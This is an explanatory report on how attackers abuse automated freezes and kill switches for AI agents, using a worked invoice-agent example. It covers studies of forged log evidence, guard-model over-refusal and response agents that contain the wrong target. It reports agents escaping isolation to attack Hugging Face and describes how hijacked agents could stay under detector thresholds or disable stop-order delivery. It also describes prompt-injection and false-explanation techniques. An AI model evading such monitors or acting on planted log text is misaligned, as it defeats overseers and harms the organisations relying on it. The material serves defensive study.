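# Abuse of automated freezes against AI agents, and safeguards against it

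## How automated containment of AI agents works, and the two ways to abuse it

An AI agent is a language model with tools, credentials and a task that can act without a person approving each step. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and pay bills. An agent that malfunctions or is taken over by an intruder keeps working at machine speed, so security teams have begun to let software restrict an agent as soon as a detector reports a problem, before a person reviews it. This is automated containment, and it includes every measure from slowing an agent down to shutting it down.

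Attackers can abuse automated containment in two ways. Someone who wants a company's payments to fail can try to make the company's defences freeze the agent that sends them, and someone who has hijacked that agent can try to keep the defences from acting. Both are forms of response weaponisation, which means deliberately causing or blocking an automated response to do harm.

The argument for taking people out of the first decision is speed. Participants at a workshop convened by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in internal cyber-security tests escaped their isolation, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share models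 and data. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*.

### What an agent needs in order to act

An AI agent's model runs inside a harness, the software that connects it to files, accounts and tools and so determines which actions it can take. Guidance from the US cyber-security agencies and four allied governments also lists permissions, external data sources and memory as parts of an agent, according to a summary by the law firm Reed Smith.

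Take an invented manufacturer whose agent pays supplier invoices. The agent reads invoices from a shared mailbox, looks up the matching purchase order in the accounting system and instructs the bank to pay. It depends on four things, and a defender can cut each of them:

- Model access. The harness sends text to a language model, usually on another company's servers, and gets back the next step. Without the model the agent cannot plan, though payments already in the bank's queue still go out.
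- Credentials. The agent holds a token for the mailbox, an account in the accounting system and a key for the bank's payment interface. Once the bank stops honouring the key, the agent can plan payments but cannot make them.
- Tools. The harness offers the model a "send payment" function, and an administrator can remove that one function and leave the agent able to read and sort invoices.
- Network. A blocked connection cuts the agent off from everything outside its own machine, including the systems that it was using properly.

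Telling the model to stop does not cut off any of these. Homeland Security Newswire points out that a convincing instruction to stop is worth little if the AI can keep using its tools. It recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and then checks that they have lost access and are doing nothing. It also recommends running the drill on agents working as a team, because tests of single agents can miss what agents accomplish together.

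### From evidence to record

The **evidence** is the manufacturer's logs. On the last working day of the quarter, they show the invoice agent making fifteen times its usual number of calls to the accounting system, and the bank refusing several payments to unfamiliar accounts. In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular lists sudden spikes in call rates, unusually large data pulls and repeated permission denials as behaviour to watch for. All of these have innocent explanations too. The end of a quarter brings more invoices, and suppliers sometimes change banks.

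A detector (a rule, a model or a person) uses the evidence to reach a **verdict**, such as that the agent is probably compromised. The next step is the **choice of response**. A response rule fixes which response is permitted for each class of evidence and class of agent. For example, the manufacturer might let software freeze a payment agent on this evidence, but let only a person withdraw the agent's bank key.

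The system then issues an **order**, a message that names the agent, the response and whoever is responsible for it. **Enforcement** happens at one or more enforcement points, which check whether an agent may act and block it if it may not. For the invoice agent, these could be a gateway between the harness and the tools, the identity service that issues its tokens, and the bank. If an order reaches only the gateway, the agent can still act if it holds a key that works without going through the gateway.

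An hour later an analyst learns that two suppliers have merged and moved their accounts. She lifts the freeze, which is the **release**. The **record** remains, ideally as a signed, tamper-evident receipt of who ordered the response, on what evidence and with what effect. If the same agent is frozen again at the next quarter-end, the company can use the record to work out whether the cause is a badly tuned detector or an attacker.

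An attacker can interfere at any of these points. They can corrupt the evidence with a false log entry, use a stolen administrator account to issue an order that looks authentic, or phone the analyst with a plausible story that may get the agent released early.

### The ladder of responses

Responses differ in how much they stop and in how much they destroy. The two do not always rise together.

| Response | What it does | What the invoice agent's owner loses |
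|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Limits how fast or how often the agent may act | Time; some invoices miss their due dates |
| Pause | Has the harness finish the current step and start no new one | Time, and the work that waits on the agent |
| Freeze | Has enforcement points outside the agent refuse all its actions, while its state stays intact | Time, plus the staff hours to sort out payments caught halfway |
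| Revocation | Withdraws the agent's credentials, which someone must issue anew | Access everywhere those credentials worked, including for other programs that share them |
| Termination | Ends the agent's process and discards its working state | The unfinished task, the working memory and, unless someone copied it first, evidence of what happened |

A pause works only if the harness obeys it, so it suits an agent that is merely overloaded but is unreliable when an intruder controls the harness. Termination stops little more than a properly enforced freeze would, and it can erase evidence that investigators need. If the terminated agent's credentials stay valid, an intruder who copied them can keep using them.

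The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, sets out a similar ladder of responses for whole models: throttling, disabling a capability, suspension and shutdown. It also includes moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, which company tools could usefully copy. At the manufacturer, a clerk or a simpler program would take over the payment run while the agent is frozen. This would not stop a hijacker, but it would make a malicious freeze much less profitable.

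The target of a response matters as much as the rung. Freezing the invoice agent affects one company and its suppliers, whereas suspending the model behind it affects every customer of that model. A response's blast radius is the set of agents, services and people it affects. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat and a sponsor of the bill, argues for graduated steps by citing an episode from June 2026, when an export-control directive from the Commerce Department led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline. He writes that Washington had no option between doing nothing and a shutdown with worldwide effects.

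### Two abuses that pull against each other

False containment means containing an agent that was behaving legitimately. It can happen by accident, or an attacker can cause it deliberately. The attacker can do this without breaking into the invoice agent, either by making it look compromised or by forging a convincing order to stop it. He may want suppliers to go unpaid, the manufacturer to look insolvent, or staff to pay invoices by hand under time pressure, when a fraudulent one is more likely to get through.

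Suppressed containment means preventing, delaying or undoing a justified containment. An intruder who controls the invoice agent may keep its behaviour just within the detector's limits, disable the service that delivers stop orders, or persuade an analyst that the alarm was false. The damage comes from what the agent does while it remains uncontained.

Defences against the two kinds of abuse conflict, and a short calculation shows why. Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that the agent is compromised, *H* the harm that a freeze prevents if it is, and *C* the cost of freezing it if it is not. Freezing has the lower expected cost when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, when *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*). Suppose a wrongful freeze costs the manufacturer $2,000 in late fees and staff time, and a hijacked agent could send $198,000 to a thief. The threshold is then 2,000 / 200,000, so the company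 should freeze the agent if the probability that it is compromised is above 1 per cent.

An attacker who wants a false freeze therefore has to create only that much suspicion. The more harm an agent could do, the lower the sensible bar for stopping it, and the easier a false accusation becomes. Raising the bar to 50 per cent makes the accusation harder to stage, but it also lets a real hijacker work undisturbed as long as suspicion stays below that level. *C* is also less stable than the formula suggests. A company that estimates it from past mistaken freezes will set it too low, because an attacker picks the hour at which a stoppage does the most damage.

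Many safeguards against one kind of abuse make the other easier. Requiring two people to confirm a freeze makes a forged order harder to pass, but gives a hijacker minutes to act before the second person responds. A time limit on freezes reduces the damage from a false one, but a dangerous agent can resume acting if nobody renews the freeze. A fail-closed design, which denies all actions when the authorising component cannot be reached, stops an intruder from escaping control by disabling that component. However, it also lets anyone who can disable the component halt every agent that depends on it.

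The scope of a freeze also involves a tradeoff. Stopping one agent at a time limits the damage from a false freeze, but it would have been a weak response to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face together. A few measures do seem to help against both kinds of abuse, mainly proof that an order is genuine and evidence from records that neither the agent nor an outsider can write to. They make a false freeze harder to cause without slowing a justified one.

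### The spread of stop controls in 2026

Several security companies now sell such controls. CrowdStrike has added an "AI Kill Switch" to Falcon Guardian, its product for monitoring agents inside a company. According to CrowdStrike, as reported in TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*, the software first stops the agent from executing, currently at a gateway and soon on the machine where it runs. It then keeps the agent from relaunching on that machine or group of machines and blocks it from the company network. An authorised administrator triggers the stop, and an audit trail records each action.

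JetStream Security claims it can stop a single agent by withdrawing the entitlements specific to that agent, according to Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents*. The company says the shutdown is reversible and that its system records who acted and when. Trust3 AI offers a switch that a person can trigger or that triggers automatically when an agent's security score falls below a preset threshold. TechRadar also lists Straiker, Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS and Cisco's AI Defense among the products that can block an agent.

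These descriptions come from sellers, and the two news reports repeat them without testing them, but they do show what an attacker would target. If only an administrator can use the switch, the targets are the administrator's account and judgement, and a hijacker can keep acting until the administrator responds. If a score triggers the switch, the target is whatever feeds the score. IT Brew adds that when AI is embedded in business software, it is unclear whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer controls the switch.

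The most detailed proposal in Congress is the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), introduced on 23 July 2026. In announcing the bill, Rep. Ted Lieu's office argued that no current law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut a system down. The bill would cover firms that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems trained with more than $100 million of computing power. The manufacturer is far below these thresholds, but its model supplier may well be above them.

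Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require advanced models to have a kill switch and let the companies that develop them decide when to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul objected (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). The day before, Stanciuc had found no timetable for a vote on any of the Senate's AI bills (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026). The House had one week of business left before a break until after the midterm elections (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). An IT Brew article written after 28 September still describes this bill and another kill-switch bill as proposals. A further House proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have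 NIST write guidelines for tracking and controlling agents.

The U.S. House bill offers some protection against wrongful stops, though mostly to AI developers. Under the sponsors' 13 July draft, the Secretary of Homeland Security may order a company to act after determining that a serious incident has occurred, and the action must be proportionate to the incident. The Secretary must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when setting the standing rules on shutdown capability. A company has 48 hours to petition against an order, which stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and the petition is considered denied if there is no response by then. A company stopped by mistake could therefore wait a week before turning to a federal appeals court.

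The manufacturer would get less, because the bill entitles users to notice of an order "to the extent practicable" but lets only the AI company petition, even though an order could suspend a single account. The bill also sets fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an order but none for causing a mistaken one. It addresses suppression more directly, by making sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction one of the incidents that allow the Secretary to step in.

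Press accounts do not make clear whether Kennedy's bill contains any remedy for a mistaken stop. Paul did touch on the downside of stopping useful systems when he objected to the bill, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses drug prescriptions.

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for handling incidents in the training and evaluation of "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies must now use for AI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that the practices are voluntary and build on NIST's existing incident-response guidance. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but companies that deploy agents can use them too.

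According to Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?*, the recommended response includes cutting off the agent automatically, disabling the credentials it may have used, and, if the incident is severe enough, suspending the training or testing of similar agents. The agencies also call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports. Under such a policy, an attacker can no longer keep an agent running by disabling its monitor. But if a company applied the policy mechanically to the agents that pay its bills, anyone able to disrupt the monitor could stop them all. In a laboratory, a needless halt only wastes some computing time, which may be why the agencies were willing to accept that risk.

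Some of the practices reduce wrongful stops indirectly. The agencies advise operators to attack their own monitors in tests before relying on them, and to use several monitoring models, ideally from different families, that can check one another. But the guide's central term, "control incident", leaves out much of what a malicious freeze would involve. It covers "uninstructed" actions, and National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that actions caused by an adversary's prompt injection (instructions planted in material the agent reads) count as instructed. If a rigged invoice made the manufacturer's agent misbehave and automated defences froze it, the misbehaviour would not by itself be a control incident.

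An executive of the security company Mitiga adds, in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that the guide lists the model, harness, host and network as layers to monitor but omits identities and access tokens, through which a deployed agent acts. Mitiga sells monitoring, and the guide does refer readers to a separate report on protecting identity tokens. The criticism still seems right for the invoice agent, because the bank's own log records which key requested which payment, and a hijacked agent cannot rewrite that log. NIST also plans to revise its general incident-response guidance. MeriTalk reports that one part under consideration would deal with cyber-security incidents involving AI systems, and an attack on the stop mechanism itself would fit best there.

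## Forged evidence that makes a legitimate agent look hostile

An attacker who can write to a detector's input can cause the detector to produce a wrong result even when it works as designed. Security researchers described this problem in the 1990s.

### What the attack needs

The attack works only when three conditions hold at once:

- Writable evidence. Someone outside the organisation can add to, or alter, what the detector reads.
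- Misplaced blame. The detector attributes that evidence to the victim instead of to the person who produced it.
- An unchecked response. The restriction takes effect before anyone compares the evidence with a source that the attacker cannot write to.

Account lockout is an everyday example. Many login systems count wrong passwords against the username entered and lock the account after a handful of them. Anyone who knows the username and can reach the login page can therefore lock the owner out. Software accounts have the same weakness. If the manufacturer's invoice agent logs in to the accounting system with a username and password, and the login page is open to the internet, a stranger who knows the username can hold up supplier payments by entering wrong passwords.

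Removing any one of the conditions stops this attack, but doing so usually has a drawback. The company can move the login page to a private network, so that strangers cannot add failed logins to the evidence. It can count failures against the visitor's network address instead of the account, which identifies the source more accurately but lets someone with many addresses keep guessing passwords. Or it can require a second sign of trouble before it locks the account, which gives a real intruder more time.

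Careless reading of a genuine log can also put the blame on the wrong party. Some programs scan a server's log and block network addresses that cause repeated failures. A log line often includes text the visitor supplied, and a program that searches the whole line for an address may mistake one the visitor typed for the visitor's own. Antivirus software that quarantines any file containing a known pattern of bytes runs a similar risk, because an outsider may be able to get that pattern into a file the victim needs, such as the one where a mail program stores incoming messages.

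### Network detectors and worm filters

By 1998 most commercial intrusion detectors could respond automatically to what they detected. According to Ptacek and Newsham's *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (1998), these countermeasures ranged from closing connections to changing router filter lists, and operators could add their own response programs to products that only raised alarms. The paper warns that an intruder might feed a detector false information to distract staff or frame someone else, and that attackers could fool the countermeasures into reacting against legitimate use of the network, often without anyone noticing.

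The simplest way to make a legitimate agent look hostile is to spoof its traffic. The sender of an internet packet fills in its return address and can enter a false one. Suppose a detector has a router block any address that appears to send attack traffic, based on the packets alone. Anyone can then send such packets with a supplier's address on them, and the router will discard the supplier's real traffic.

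Ptacek and Newsham also explain that a network detector has trouble noticing when something is wrong because it reads copies of passing traffic and has to infer what the receiving machine did with it. They exploited this by sending packets that the detector accepted and the receiving machine rejected. All four popular products they tested were vulnerable to each type of attack they tried. Those attacks aimed to hide an intrusion or disable the detector, so the tests are only indirect evidence about framing. But a detector that cannot tell whether a packet had any effect may well treat a harmless one as evidence against its supposed sender.

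*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) examines systems that researchers were then building to look for new internet worms and automatically produce signatures, the patterns that a filter at the edge of a network uses to discard traffic. According to *Paper 4* (2007), a reader's blog summary of the work, many of these systems used one method to spot suspicious traffic and another to derive the signature, often by taking the longest run of bytes that the suspicious samples had in common. An attacker could send samples that looked suspicious for one reason but also all contained the same ordinary content. The system would then learn to block the ordinary content, which is why the attack is called an "allergy" attack.

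In this case, the signature marks a piece of content as malicious, and everyone whose traffic contains that content is blamed without the attacker impersonating anybody.

One defense is to compare each new signature with a collection of normal traffic and discard any that match. Chung and Mok (2007) argued that this fails when normal traffic has certain characteristics that are common in practice, and they devised two attacks that the check cannot stop. Part of the difficulty is that a collection of last month's traffic cannot contain a web page that the company publishes tomorrow.

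The same objection applies to a company that plans to protect its agents by comparing alarms with a record of their normal behaviour. The invoice agent's activity during the quarter-end rush will not match its usual record, and an attacker can wait until then.

### Eighteen accounts in a test domain

*Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), published by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, applies the idea to a widely used product. It describes a technique in which an attacker deliberately drives a detector to high confidence so that the automated defence cuts the company off from its own systems.

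CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports that Enriquez tested it by building a small company network with 18 user accounts, protected by Microsoft Defender XDR, and imitating a human intruder in several of the accounts. Once Defender's confidence passed its threshold, its "automatic attack disruption" feature disabled all 18 accounts, including the local domain administrator's, and the domain became inaccessible.

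This result fits the three conditions only in part, because the hostile activity ran through the accounts themselves. CSO Online does not explain how a real attacker would gain control of them, and someone who had stolen the credentials for all 18 would not really be forging evidence. Disabling any one of the accounts would be reasonable. The harm would come from disabling them all at once, which would leave no administrator to restore them. The case for calling this forgery would be much stronger if an attacker could produce the same signals from one or two footholds.

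Many signals are weak corroboration if one person can produce them all, as Enriquez did in the test. Microsoft describes attack disruption as drawing on signals from across its security products and considering the attack as a whole, which is still a clear improvement on a router that reacts to one packet.

A related Defender feature cuts a device off from the network. Microsoft says the feature acts only on verdicts at a threshold that the company keeps at 99 per cent precision, meaning that 99 out of 100 such verdicts are correct. That figure is an average, so an attacker can do a lot of damage without changing it much. Suppose the feature isolates 1,000 devices a year and is wrong about 10 of them. An attacker who framed another 18 devices of their choosing would reduce the precision only to 990 / 1,018, or about 97 per cent. If the hostile activity runs through the victims' accounts,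 as it did in Enriquez's lab, each verdict might count as correct, in which case the precision would not fall at all.

Enriquez also recounts a real incident from the spring of 2025, in which nobody was trying to abuse the defences. An employee entered a password on a phishing site. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts did not realise that software had done this, so they mistook the restrictions for signs of an intruder spreading through the network and called in the security leadership.

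The response had itself become misleading evidence, and something similar could easily happen with agents. A freeze produces a run of refused requests, which is one of the signs detectors check for. A second detector that has no record of the freeze could count those refusals against the agent.

The paper recommends governance controls, safeguards that factor in an account's privileges, and system-wide limits. Microsoft told CSO Online that it had no comment on the research. It advises customers to leave automatic disruption on, since even a few extra minutes can help an intruder, and to exclude particular users, devices or address ranges where necessary. Customers can also reverse any automated action. Excluding the administrator would probably have kept Enriquez's domain usable, but the automated defence would then not lock out an intruder who stole that account.

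Johannes Ullrich, SANS's dean of research, argues for careful tuning, warning that attackers can otherwise use these features to disrupt administrators' accounts and slow the response. But tuning may be getting harder. Prinos and Brush (2026), who work for the security-testing company Horizon3.ai, describe leading products of this type as black boxes in which autonomous AI components increasingly replace the customer's own policies. Customers will then struggle to find out how much of the evidence an outsider could write.

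### False explanations in system logs

The detectors described so far count events or match patterns. A language model also reads the text of log entries, which gives outsiders another way to mislead it. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) studies AI agents that manage computer systems, known as AIOps (AI for IT operations). When an alarm goes off, such an agent reads the system's logs and measurements, works out a probable cause, and proposes or carries out a repair.

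Earlier researchers had steered automated network defences by tampering with this sort of data, but their attackers had a privileged position inside the network. The attacker in the new study can use only the application's public interface and knows nothing about the agent. He sends requests that fail. Applications tend to log failed requests with some of their text, so he includes a plausible but false explanation of the failure and a "repair" that would weaken the system. If he sends enough of these requests, he also sets off the alarm that starts the agent.

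Pasquini and colleagues ran the attack against three test applications (a social network, a shop and a hotel-booking service), using two agent designs, two OpenAI models and three kinds of harmful repair. They tested each of the 36 combinations five times. On average, the agent adopted the attacker's repair in 90 per cent of trials. The researchers used a separate language model to check whether the agent's repair matched the attacker's, and found no mistakes in the 20 results they reviewed by hand.

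The rate was lowest for the hotel service, at 82 per cent. On that service, an outsider could affect only records of the web addresses visitors requested, and encoding those addresses garbled the outsider's text.

For comparison, the researchers replaced the false explanations with ten standard prompt injections, which give the model direct orders. They tested these on the configuration that had been easiest to attack, and none worked. In more than half of the runs, the agent recognised the entries as malicious. So the models had learned to distrust orders in a log but still accepted false explanations.

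Commercial filters did no better. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 missed all the false explanations, and DataSentinel, an academic detector, caught 15 per cent.

A human reviewer might not catch the false diagnoses either, because the agents often added true details that the attacker had never supplied, such as the exact version of the server software. An analyst who saw correct information that an outsider should not have would have more reason to trust the rest of the report.

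Nobody in these experiments tried to get an agent frozen. Pasquini and colleagues expect the technique to carry over to AI systems that investigate security alerts, where a false explanation might blame an innocent agent, but they leave that to future research. The models tested are also old. GPT-4o adopted the attacker's repair in 96 per cent of trials and the newer GPT-4.1 in 84 per cent, so current models may well resist better. Even so, the study meets all three conditions, with much less access than Enriquez's test needed. The attacker could write to the log from outside, the agent took the attacker's text for the system's own diagnosis, and a fully automated set-up would apply the repair with no further check.

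### What outsiders can write about the invoice agent

The manufacturer's defences could draw on a range of evidence about the invoice agent, and outsiders have very different degrees of access to it.

| Evidence | Can an outsider write to it? | How it could mislead a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier emails and invoices | Yes, anyone with the mailbox address can | A message may contain text that resembles a security alert about the agent |
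| Results from tools, such as a purchase-order lookup | In part, because suppliers fill in some of the fields | A supplier's words may pass for the accounting system's |
| Logs that several programs share | In part, because programs copy visitors' text into them | A false entry may carry the agent's name |
| Failed logins to the agent's accounts | Yes, if the login page is open to the internet | A stranger's guesses count against the agent |
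| The gateway's record of tool calls | Only indirectly, through text that the agent reads and acts on | The entry is true, but an outsider prompted the call |
| The bank's log of payment requests | Only with a copy of the agent's key | A thief's requests look like the agent's |
| Attestation | No, short of breaking into the component that signs it | A clean result may hide the fact that an email has misled the agent |

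Attestation is a signed statement of which program and settings are running, made by hardware or software outside the agent's control. It can disprove a claim that someone has replaced the agent's software, but it cannot show that the agent is behaving well, since a rigged invoice may have misled the approved software.

The gateway's record is harder to classify. An outsider cannot edit it, but can create a genuine entry by using an invoice to trick the agent into requesting a payment to a stranger. Freezing the agent would then be a fair response to what it did, but would also delay everyone else's payments, which may be what the attacker wanted. More reliable records do not solve this, but it would help if the gateway could refuse that one payment and set the invoice aside while the rest of the queue continues.

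Forgery makes a warning sign less reliable, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that an intruder controls the agent on 1 day in 1,000, and that a certain pattern appears in the shared log on 90 per cent of those days and on 0.1 per cent of ordinary days. When the pattern appears, the probability of a compromise is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.000999), or about 47 per cent. If outsiders forge the pattern on a further 1 per cent of ordinary days, that probability drops to about 8 per cent.

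That is still well above 1 per cent, the point at which freezing this agent becomes worthwhile on the costs assumed earlier. A company that has only the shared log should therefore keep freezing the agent, even though it knows most of the alarms are forgeries.

The bank's log can help clear the agent. If 95 per cent of compromises leave traces there and the log shows none today, the probability of compromise falls to about 0.4 per cent and the agent can keep working. The 95 per cent is the doubtful assumption, because a hijacker who has not yet tried to pay anyone leaves no trace at the bank. A clean log is therefore weaker evidence in the first minutes of an attack than it is later.

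### Provenance labels and sanitised evidence

A detector can weigh evidence in this way only if it has a reliable record of where each item came from. Provenance labelling marks each item with the component that recorded it and the parties who could have influenced its content. Input sanitising removes or masks the parts that outsiders could have written.

Pasquini and colleagues propose a defence called AIOpsShield. Before the maintenance agent goes into service, the defender sends requests containing a harmless marker word to every public entry point of the application, then searches the logs for that word. Outsiders can write to any log field where the marker appears. The software uses these entries to prepare templates that label those fields as untrusted.

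When the agent later asks for a log, AIOpsShield replaces the content of each untrusted field with a neutral name such as "User#12". The same content always gets the same name, so the agent can still tell when one username appears in forty errors. Human investigators keep the original log.

The three test applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. With these in place, all the repeated attacks failed, but they were the same attacks as before, so they do not show how well the defence would work against an attacker who had studied it. The researchers also gave an agent 12 ordinary maintenance tasks, three times each, to see whether the masking interfered with its work. The agent succeeded 18 times without AIOpsShield and 17 times with it. The comparison is small, but it gives no sign that the masking greatly reduces performance.

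Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that the defender may miss an entry point and that some log entries have no regular structure for a template to match. A language model writes many of the templates, so they suggest that a person check them. They also acknowledge that the method doesn't help if an attacker gets a malicious tool into the agent's toolbox, because the tool's output never passes through the fields that the defender tested.

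Automated freezes face a more basic problem, because sanitising removes the text an outsider wrote but not the events they caused. The alarm in these experiments went off when the application produced more than 100 web errors within a minute, which an outsider can cause by requesting pages that do not exist. AIOpsShield would correctly let that alarm through, since the errors are real. If the alarm triggered a freeze directly, an attacker could cause one without writing any text.

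The invoice agent also differs from a maintenance agent in that it must read what suppliers send, whereas user-supplied text rarely helps diagnose a server fault. The masking would therefore have to be applied to the detector's input instead. A detector can usually work from the type of action, the amount, the account and the time. Masking would make it less able to tell whether an invoice has misled the agent, because the supplier's text is the evidence for that.

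Labels can also mislead when information is passed on. Suppose the invoice agent summarizes an email in the shared log. If the label names only the last writer, the entry is attributed to the agent, and an outsider's accusation in the email looks like an internal report. Anything derived from an email therefore has to carry the email's label too. Applied strictly, this rule would mark nearly everything the invoice agent writes as untrusted, because nearly everything it does starts with a supplier's message.

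The manufacturer would do better to base an automatic freeze on records that the gateway and the bank make themselves. Even these need some care, since the account number in a payment request may have come from an invoice.

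## Guard models and response agents that stop the wrong target

A language model can take over two of the steps between evidence and an order to contain an agent. A guard model reads what an agent has received or is about to do, and decides whether to allow or block it. A response agent investigates an alarm with its own tools, then chooses a containment measure and carries it out.

Unlike a fixed rule that counts the bank's refusals, a guard model may change its answer because of one sentence in an invoice, since it receives both its instructions and its evidence as text. *StateFence* (2026), a proposed defence for AI agents in security teams, lists some places where attackers can put such text: web addresses, command lines, the text a browser sends to identify itself, ticket comments, and notes copied from analysts.

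*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) describes the same problem with seized disks. A model can treat a sentence planted on the disk as an instruction, where a human examiner would read it as a claim. In one demonstration, plain text on a disk made a model relabel photographs it could not see. Human review is a limited safeguard, because the model reads material that the examiner has no time to open.

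A model can stop a legitimate agent when nobody has tried to mislead it (unprovoked over-reaction) or because an attacker has written text that changes its verdict (induced over-reaction). Only a test with and without the attacker's text can separate the two. If a guard wrongly stops 3 per cent of legitimate agents without the text and 40 per cent with it, the text accounts for 37 percentage points. Better tuning may reduce the 3 per cent, but reducing the other 37 points calls for keeping outsiders' text away from the guard.

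An attacker can also exploit a response agent that over-reacts on its own. If the agent tends to isolate healthy machines when it handles a real incident, the attacker can stage a minor break-in and let the agent do the damage.

### Guard models that block safe requests

In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) looked for ways to make guard models reject harmless requests, whereas most research on these models has tried to get harmful requests past them. One target was Llama Guard 3, a freely available model that labels a conversation safe or unsafe.

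Chat programs often wrap the user's words in a stored template before sending them on. The attacker in this study can alter that template, for example through a software flaw or by offering a doctored version for download. In the study, adding about 30 harmless-looking characters made Llama Guard 3 reject more than 97 per cent of safe requests. The automated search that found these characters needed the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, which anyone can download.

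The researchers also attacked ChatGPT models through fine-tuning, the extra training customers use to adapt a model. Twenty poisoned examples made a model refuse 78 per cent of requests.

Both attacks need access that an ordinary outsider lacks, and someone who can rewrite a template on the victim's computer could break the program directly. Zhang and colleagues reply that their attack is stealthier. Access is easier to get against AI agents, because the manufacturer's invoice agent takes in strangers' text all day and a guard that checks its work will read some of it. The attacker would still have to find wording that works on that particular guard.

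Guards also block safe requests when no attacker is involved. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) tests a guard for agents on 2,000 single turns of conversation. In its basic configuration, the guard wrongly blocked 37 turns and wrongly approved 249. With both an allowlist and a blocklist, it wrongly approved 20, the fewest of any configuration, but wrongly blocked 82. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes how attackers can also delay an agent by causing some guards to reason at great length.

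### Response agents in a simulated break-in

Isolating a server is a much more serious step than blocking a request. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) tested how often response agents take steps this serious against the wrong target.

Each episode simulates a break-in that begins with a phishing email. One language model plays the intruder, who uses a stolen password, moves to another machine, reaches sensitive data and tries to send it out. The intruder can choose between variants of the attack but must follow that order. The model under test plays the defender. In up to 15 steps, it can search logs, open emails and alerts, isolate a machine, block an internet domain, reset a user's account or submit its report. The intruder keeps advancing unless the defender contains it. Scoring depends only on the defender's actions, not on what its report claims.

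Barnes ran four models through 40 episodes each.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment ("false positive rate") | Containment actions preceded by a check of trusted evidence | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% | 10.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
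| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% | 9.0 |

A "false positive" here is an episode with at least one wrong containment action. GPT-5.2's rate of 82.5 per cent means that it acted against a wrong target in 33 of its 40 episodes, not that 82.5 per cent of its actions were wrong. The models took 0.42 to 0.44 wrong actions for every correct one, so about three actions in ten were wrong. When they acted, all four identified the real threat but also stopped wrong targets.

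Three of the four models took most of their containment actions without first checking trusted evidence about the particular machine, domain or user they were about to contain.

Much of Claude Sonnet 4.5's apparent advantage in restraint over the other models comes from 15 episodes in which it contained nothing. It made a wrong move in 18 of the 25 episodes in which it acted, or 72 per cent. The equivalent rate was 70 per cent for DeepSeek 3.2, 77 per cent for Gemini 3 and 82.5 per cent for GPT-5.2. Waiting longer therefore seems to have helped only a little once a model decided to act. Every episode involved a real intruder, so Sonnet 4.5 left the intruder uncontained in those 15 episodes, which the scoring does not penalise.

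The scoring also obscures wrong actions. It awards a point for a correct containment and deducts half a point for a wrong one, up to a limit. Sonnet 4.5 had the fewest episodes with a wrong action but earned the lowest total reward of the four models. A company choosing a response agent by total reward would have picked DeepSeek 3.2, which scored highest but acted on a wrong target in 65 per cent of episodes.

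Barnes also injected text into the evidence and counted a violation when the defender used a detail, such as a domain name, that appeared only in that text. Violation rates were 0 to 7 per cent for crude commands to override the defender's instructions and 0 to 10 per cent for complex texts, such as those in several steps or languages. Rates were highest for text written to fit the context of the investigation, at 25 per cent for GPT-5.2, 20 for Sonnet 4.5 and 15 for the other two models. The false explanations in system logs that fooled maintenance agents, described earlier, worked in a similar way.

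These violations cannot account for most of the wrong actions, because the three rates combined come to less than half of each model's false positive rate. Much of the over-reaction may therefore have been unprovoked, but the experiment cannot settle this without a comparison set free of injected text. The injected text may have made a model more likely to over-react even when the model copied no detail from it. The measure is also poorly suited to detecting framing. An attacker who wants the manufacturer's payment server isolated would name that server, but the name also appears in many genuine logs, so a model that uses it has not necessarily copied it from the injected text.

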